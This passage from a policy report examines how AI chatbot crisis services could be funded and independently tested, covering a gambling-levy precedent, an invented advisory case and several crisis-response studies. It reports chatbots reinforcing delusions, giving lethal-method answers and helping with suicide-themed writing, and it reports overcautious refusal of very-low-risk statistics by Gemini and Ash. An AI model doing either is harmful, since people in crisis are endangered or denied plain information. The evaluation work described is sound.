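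Both sides may be partly right. Good governance can stop a donor from interfering, but patients may still be uncomfortable with a clinic that a betting company helped to fund, and a charity may still adopt its donor's assumptions.

### How the gambling levy works

The levy began in April 2025, and the first payments were due that October. Companies pay a percentage of their gross gambling yield, roughly the money they keep after paying out winnings. The rate is 1.1 percent for most online gambling, 0.5 percent for casinos and betting shops, 0.2 percent for bingo halls and racecourse bookmakers, and 0.1 percent for some smaller categories. According to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*, the levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. Public bodies now decide how to spend the money.

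| Purpose | Share | Who commissions the work | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 20% | UK Research and Innovation, a public funder, with a small part for the gambling regulator | Inviting applications for grants |
| Prevention | 30% | The health department's Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID) in England, and the Scottish and Welsh governments | OHID's fund for England names 40 charities and groups |
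| Treatment | 50% | NHS England, and the Scottish and Welsh governments | NHS England took over in April |

The change was difficult for some services. GambleAware closed on 31 March 2026. In a farewell letter to MPs, its last chief executive, Anna Hargrave, warned that the new system had no leader and no national strategy. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware* (2026), she also feared that services using separate record systems could miss patients at risk of suicide. GambleAware had wanted to run the new system itself, so it had a reason to find fault, but others can check the specific problems she raised.

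SBC News (2026) reported that Gamban, which makes software that blocks gambling sites, lost its funding in England because OHID would not support a limited company. The company closed a joint programme that combined free blocking software with support for gamblers. In November OHID added Gamban to its prevention fund after all, Tupikova (2026) reported in *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*. The government also offered three-month grants to charities that had lost funding in the change.

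The future of gambling treatment is uncertain because the government is abolishing NHS England. NHS England expects regional health boards to commission services from April 2027 (*Gambling Harms Treatment Programme*). Even with public money, the NHS depends on one charity, GamCare, to run the national helpline. GamCare owns the phone number, according to NHS England's procurement notice *National Gambling Helpline*, so callers might still ring the old number if another organisation took over.

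The levy has also not settled how strictly to regulate gambling. OHID told a committee of MPs that advertising was "slightly out of the scope of the levy" and that prevention was working "through the levy and not through regulation". In the House of Commons' *Gambling-related harms* (2025), the committee doubted that OHID could prevent harm without considering advertising. Levy funding also does not by itself give researchers data to analyse. The committee noted that gambling companies still held detailed data on their customers, and wanted the government to make them share more of it.

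### Would a levy on AI developers work?

Detailed proposals to make AI developers pay for crisis services are hard to find, but there are precedents in related industries. A 2020 US law lets states add a fee to phone bills to support the 988 crisis line, and several have done so. In 2019 a cross-party group of British MPs proposed taking 0.5 percent of social media companies' profits for research and education on young people's mental health.

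Suppose that chatbot developers earn $1 billion a year in one country and pay 1 percent of it, or $10 million, into a fund for helplines and research. A public body with no role in regulating chatbots chooses the recipients. No developer could then withdraw a helpline's grant because the helpline had criticised it, and the helpline would gain nothing by pleasing any one company.

The fund would still depend on the industry's income. Dan Waugh of the consultancy Regulus Partners warned that policies that shrink the regulated gambling market would also shrink the gambling levy. In the chatbot example, if limits on long sessions cut developers' revenue by 3 percent, the fund would lose $300,000. That loss is a much weaker reason to stay silent than the risk of losing a whole grant. The government could mostly remove this incentive by setting the total according to what the services need and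 then dividing it among developers by their share of users, so that the fund would not shrink if people used chatbots less.

Charging developers for each crisis referral would be a mistake because it would give them a reason to refer fewer people, even though it looks fair because referrals create work for helplines. Charging by total revenue would make a company that mainly sells coding tools to businesses pay a lot for a problem it does little to cause. The number of people using a chatbot for personal conversation would be a better basis, though the government would need a way to check the companies' figures. It would also have to decide who pays when someone runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer.

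A levy would deal with dependence on a company's money but not on its data or free software. Ministers could also use their control of the fund to reward helplines that avoid criticising them. Developers might argue that they had already paid for the harm and shouldn't also face limits on session length. A government that introduces a levy should therefore decide separately which safety rules chatbots need.

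### The money clauses in the invented case

The suicide prevention office has agreed to advise the developer but has declined the grant and the free licences. Its helpline is still short of money, other developers may make similar offers, and some of the clinicians it wants to consult have worked for AI companies. The board adopts these rules:

1. Neither the office nor the helpline will take money directly from an AI developer. A developer may pay into a national helpline fund, three years in advance, but may not choose the recipients or take the money back. Trustees with no tie to the office or to any developer will distribute it.
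2. The office will buy its software through open competition. It may accept a free trial of up to 60 days if it first gets a written price for continuing and makes a plan for stopping. Staff who advise on chatbots will not choose the supplier.
3. Staff who advise on chatbots, and their managers, may not hold shares in an AI developer or accept pay, gifts or travel from one. Anyone who discusses a job with a developer must stop advising on its chatbot at once, and may not work for that company until a year after leaving the office.
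4. The office will pay its outside advisers itself. Anyone who has taken a developer's money in the past two years, or who sits on a developer's council, may give evidence but may not draft advice or vote on it.
5. Every three months the office will publish anything of value that it, the helpline or its advisers have received from a developer, directly or through another organisation. It will give the amount, the purpose and any conditions, and value free software at its normal price. The national auditor will check a sample of the entries each year.
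6. A board official, not the person with the conflict, will tell the panel about any conflict of interest. The panel will hear a developer's evidence at one meeting and decide at least a week later, in private.

The last rule follows from the dice experiment, and the fifth asks for details that most journals leave out.

Suppose the developer paid a psychiatrist $3,000 eight months ago to rate its chatbot's replies. The psychiatrist may know more than anyone on the panel about how the chatbot fails. Under the fourth rule, the panel can question the psychiatrist for as long as it likes, but the psychiatrist must leave before the panel starts drafting.

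The helpline fund may stay almost empty, because a developer that pays into it can't choose who benefits and gets little publicity. Callers would then keep waiting, and the office would have to ask the government for more money or for a compulsory levy. The one-year limit on jobs could also put off good applicants, particularly if developers pay much more than the office. The board could shorten the limit for junior staff who have no say in the final advice.

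## Independent testing, public reporting and the right to leave

Even if the suicide prevention office in the invented case refused all of the developer's money, it could still give bad advice, or the developer could carry out good advice badly. To find out whether either has happened, someone has to test how the chatbot responds to people in crisis. Several organisations have run such tests, and their ties to the companies whose chatbots they tested vary widely.

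### Four tests of crisis responses

OpenAI tested its own product for its October 2025 announcement estimating how many users were in crisis. RAND, a US research institute, had used government money to test three companies' chatbots (AP, *Study says AI chatbots need to fix suicide response*, 2025). *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined Ash, a mental health support chatbot. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the largest of the four tests on 31 August 2026.

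| Test | Ties to developers | Chatbots | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | OpenAI made the product and ran the test | GPT-5 and older OpenAI models | More than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm |
| RAND, August 2025 | The US National Institute of Mental Health paid | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude | 30 single questions |
| Stamatis and colleagues, January 2026 | Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash | Ash and three versions of GPT-5 | Published test questions, and 20,000 real conversations with Ash |
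| Transluce, August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic supplied data; they and Google DeepMind gave special access | 77 model versions from eight developers | More than 50,000 simulated conversations |

In OpenAI's automated test, its new version of GPT-5 met the company's standard in 91 percent of difficult conversations, up from 77 percent for the previous version. Clinicians also found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm from the new version than from GPT-4o. The improvement is probably real, since Transluce later found a similar trend. But OpenAI wrote the standard and chose the conversations, and the score doesn't measure how dangerous the other 9 percent of replies were.

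RAND's researchers worked with psychiatrists and psychologists to write 30 questions and rate the risk of answering each one. All three chatbots regularly refused to answer the six riskiest. ChatGPT consistently answered some slightly less direct questions about which methods were most lethal. The lead author, Ryan McBain, thought it should have treated those questions as a warning sign. Gemini often refused to give even basic statistics, and McBain suggested that Google might have "gone overboard". RAND had no product to protect, but its test was narrow. The researchers didn't rate the quality of the answers, and because they asked each question on its own, they couldn't detect failures that develop over a long conversation.

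Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, had them hold whole conversations with each model, and used automated judges to score the replies for 14 behaviours. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the behaviours. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 percent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves.

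According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make the test's simulated users talk more like real ones. Sharing patterns instead of chats protected users' privacy, but Transluce had to rely on the companies' summaries of conversations it could not read.

Access also affects which product a tester can examine. Most testers send messages through the interface that software developers use, because it is easy to automate, but most people use an app that may have extra safeguards. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports large differences between the two. Anthropic advises researchers not to test the developer interface if they want to measure risk in a consumer chatbot. Transluce used its special access to compare the apps with the developer interface and found that,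 apart from banners showing crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. It could test the older models only through the developer interface, so its figures for GPT-4o may differ from what ChatGPT users experienced.

### A company's study of its own chatbot

Stamatis and colleagues put RAND's 30 questions to Ash and to three versions of GPT-5, 100 times each. The table gives the share of replies that answered the question directly.

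| Risk of the question | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Low | 89% | 93% | 92% | 27% |
| Medium | 62% | 69% | 66% | 18% |
| High | 34% | 79% | 56% | 0% |
| Very high | 0% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Ash did best on the high-risk questions, but it refused nearly all the very-low-risk ones, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate, much as Gemini had in RAND's test. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 answered less often at each step up in risk, while Ash answered low- and medium-risk questions more often than very-low-risk ones. Stamatis and colleagues' own figures therefore don't support their conclusion that a model built for mental health adjusted its directness to the level of risk more appropriately than a general-purpose one.

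The paper's abstract has a similar problem. It reports that the chatbots produced "enabling or harmful content" on suicide and self-harm at rates of up to 11.27 percent for Ash and 54.4 percent for the general-purpose models. Both figures are the average shares of direct answers across all 30 questions, so a correct statistic counts as harmful.

The audit of real conversations is more informative. The team sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, from users who had agreed to let researchers use their data. An AI judge read each conversation four times and flagged possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Two psychologists then read each flagged conversation that Ash's separate safety software had missed.

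In the first batch, the judge flagged 576 conversations, of which the safety software had caught 300. The psychologists read the other 276 and found a real risk in 45. Ash itself had given crisis resources in 42 of these, and the three failures all involved self-harm rather than suicide. In the second batch, the psychologists read 68 conversations and found a risk in 35, and Ash had given crisis resources in all 35.

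The researchers counted three failures in the 800 conversations the AI judge flagged, a rate of 0.38 percent. At least 264 of those conversations involved no risk at all. Excluding them raises the rate to about 0.56 percent, which is still low. The number of cases the judge missed is a bigger uncertainty, because no psychologist read the conversations it had not flagged. The team also made the test easier to pass for the second batch, sending a conversation for review only if the judge flagged it in three of four readings instead of one. The researchers acknowledged that their estimate was a lower bound and that they had not measured false alarms or whether users got better.

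Slingshot could study real conversations because it had the data. The paper describes the three failures in enough detail for readers to judge how serious each one was.

### Why counting hotline messages is not enough

In one of the three failures, Ash gave no hotline number to a user who had an urge to self-harm, but the conversation may still have helped. The user later commented that the urge had gone away afterward. The comment can't prove that Ash kept the user safe, but a count of hotline messages would record the conversation only as a failure.

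Transluce found that newer models increasingly combined helpful and harmful behaviour in one reply, for example by urging users to seek support while still supplying the material they had asked for. A count of replies that urge users to seek support would record such a reply as a success. Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor and RAND co-author, criticised chatbots for giving the equivalent of "You should call the suicide hotline. Seeya," which he said puts the problem back on the user.

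Chatbots' failure to refer people in distress to crisis services is still a serious problem. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports a test by Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Leading models recognised distress but gave no crisis resources in about 35 percent of conversations. *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (Axios, 2026) describes a different test, in which 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. The six models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when signs of risk were subtle or emerged slowly.

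Suppose that two chatbots each have 1,000 suicidal users in a year, and that nobody gets more than one referral. The first chatbot shows 50,000 referrals and reaches 900 of the suicidal users. The second shows 1,200 and reaches 850. The first looks about 40 times more active if we only count referrals, but it reaches only 50 more people in danger and sends 49,100 referrals to people who did not need one. Some of those people may learn to ignore the message, and others may tie up a helpline. The number of referrals alone doesn't show this trade-off, and it is hard to judge whether reaching 50 more people justifies it.

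A health body would need several other measures:

- **Missed cases.** Clinicians should read a random sample of conversations that the software did not flag. If only 15 conversations in 10,000 involve suicidal thoughts, a purely random sample would have to be huge, so reviewers can read more of the borderline ones and correct for this in the calculation.
- **False alarms.** Clinicians should also read a sample of the conversations that led to a referral and judge how many users needed one.
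- **Completed referrals.** The chatbot can give each helpline a link or number that identifies the chatbot but not the user. The helpline can then count how many people made contact, how many gave up waiting and how many spoke to someone.
- **Outcomes.** Helplines can ask people who agree to it how they are a day and a month later. A developer could also randomly show users one of two referral messages that clinicians consider equally safe, and the helpline could compare how many people each message brought.

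Deaths are the most important outcome but the hardest to use. They are so rare that a test of a new referral message would need a very large number of users to detect a difference, and investigators may take months to establish the cause of a death.

Privacy limits all of these measures. People who agree to follow-up may be doing better than those who refuse, and someone in crisis is poorly placed to consent to research. The reviewers could work on secure computers that don't let them copy conversations, and the helpline could publish only totals large enough that individuals can't be identified. The health body can learn a lot this way without holding any transcripts.

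### California's reporting law

California will soon start counting referrals under *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor signed on 13 October 2025. The law covers companion chatbots, meaning those that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts products used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, because people use them for much more than that.

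First, the law bars a company from letting its chatbot talk to users unless the company has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a hotline or text line when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish the protocol's details online.

From 1 July 2027, the company must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, giving the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describing its protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The report may not include personal information. The office must post data from the report on its website. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

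An earlier version of the bill would have given the public more information. *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as it stood in July 2025, after the state Senate had passed it by 28 votes to 5.

| Requirement | July 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Published crisis protocol | Yes | Yes |
| Report how often the company detected suicidal thoughts in users | Yes | No |
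| Report how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide | Yes | No |
| Report how many crisis referrals the chatbot gave | No | Yes |
| Regular outside audits, with a public summary | Yes | No |
| Reasonable steps to avoid encouraging more use | Yes | No |
| Reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human | All users | Users the company knows are minors |

The number of referrals alone could rise because more people were in distress, more people used the chatbot, or the company had made its detector more sensitive. Reporting the number of detected cases of suicidal thoughts as well would have given a rough idea of how often a detected user got no help. A company with a poor detector would report few cases and look safe, but an outside auditor could have checked how many the detector missed.

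TechNet and other technology trade groups opposed several parts of the July version. In *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)*, an analysis for the state Assembly, Bennett (2025) quotes their argument that annual reports and outside audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models "without a significant risk reduction or benefit to users". They also wanted a narrower definition of a companion chatbot and objected to letting individuals sue. The final law dropped the audits but kept annual reports and the right to sue. The timing doesn't prove that the groups' lobbying caused the changes.

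The trade groups' concern about cost was reasonable, especially for small companies. A legislature could address it by requiring audits only of companies with many users, such as OpenAI and Google, which already give outside testers some access.

The Office of Suicide Prevention will have little ability to check the reports. The law gives it no power to inspect a company's records, and the state health department expected to handle the reporting required by the July version with existing staff. The law requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but not to publish the results. The office could make the data more useful by asking companies to volunteer their detection counts and error rates, and by listing those that refuse.

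### Separating the adviser from the evaluator

A health body that helped write a crisis protocol should not judge whether it works. If the protocol fails, the body's own advice may be to blame, so it would have the same reason to be lenient as the evaluators with ties in Parker's review.

Involving the adviser still makes sense because its clinicians know which situations worried them most, and an evaluator who ignored them might test the wrong things. The clinicians can describe a good reply before testing begins, as Transluce's clinical experts did, and leave someone else to choose the conversations, score the replies and publish the results. If they think a result is wrong, they can publish their objections next to it.

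An evaluator's independence is hard to define. Transluce followed AEF-1, a disclosure standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, according to its *Governance*. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, pointed out that the standard covers evaluation staff's current employment at the company they are testing, but not recent or upcoming employment there. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years. One co-author of Transluce's mental health report had earlier consulted for OpenAI on how persuasive AI can be.

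There is no sign that this tie softened the report, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o did badly. Transluce also published its transcripts, its scoring and a template of its contracts with the developers, so others can check its work. Still, a former consultant may hope for more work, and a company may be happy to see an old model do badly if its new one does well.

An evaluator's ties to a competitor can bias a test against the developer being tested. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which OpenAI later named as one of its outside assessors. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire's findings, but an evaluator with funding from one developer could gain from finding fault with another.

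An evaluator may also be lenient with a company to keep access to its next model. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. These terms prevent blatant interference, but a company could still decline to invite a critical evaluator back. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. If that body also chose each company's evaluator, evaluators would have much less to fear from publishing unfavorable findings.

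### The testing and exit clauses in the invented case

The suicide prevention office has agreed to advise the developer and has set its rules on money. The board now adds terms on testing, publication and leaving:

1. Every three months the developer will report how many conversations its software flagged, how many referrals the chatbot showed and how many users opened the helpline link, broken down by age group and length of conversation. The evaluator's clinicians may read a sample of conversations from users who have consented, on secure computers. The office will not see individual conversations.
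2. The office and the evaluator may publish any result. The developer gets 14 days to point out factual errors, personal information or details that could help someone get around a safeguard, but it can't block publication. If people are in immediate danger, the office may warn the public at once.
3. The national research funder will choose and pay the evaluator. Nobody who advised on the protocol may take part, nor may anyone who has worked for, advised or owned shares in any AI developer in the past four years. Evaluators may not discuss a job with a developer until a year after they finish.
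4. Before testing starts, the office and the evaluator will publish the measures and the pass marks. They will cover missed cases, false alarms and completed calls, with separate results for long conversations. The evaluator will test the app that the public uses, without telling the developer when.
5. The agreement ends after two years unless the board votes to renew it, and the board may not vote until it has read the latest evaluation.
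6. The office may leave at any time with 30 days' notice. It must leave if the developer withholds data for more than a month, misrepresents the office's role, or fails the same measure in two evaluations running. The developer must then stop mentioning the office, but the helpline's details stay in the chatbot and the helpline keeps answering.

The second clause protects the office's freedom to criticise, which an ordinary confidentiality agreement might otherwise take away. There is some precedent for not treating a chatbot's answers as trade secrets. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, a template from the US standards agency, classifies an application's replies to the agency's testers as non-proprietary data.

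Suppose the first evaluation finds that the chatbot fails to refer 3 percent of simulated users who describe a suicide plan in a short conversation, and 18 percent of those who describe one after three hours. The limit is 5 percent for both. The office's clinicians advise the developer to end certain long conversations much sooner. The developer objects that some users have no one else to talk to, and proposes to connect them to the helpline without ending the conversation.

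The developer could be right, and the agreement lets it try its own approach. The test in the fourth clause is how many people the chatbot misses, not whether the developer adopted a particular session limit. If the developer's approach brings that figure below 5 percent without a large rise in false alarms, the office has no reason to insist on its own approach.

Six months later the figure is 16 percent. The board publishes the result and withdraws, as the sixth clause requires. The office loses no money or software by leaving, because it never took either from the developer. It does lose the quarterly data, which it had started using to plan night staffing, and has to go back to the helpline's own records.
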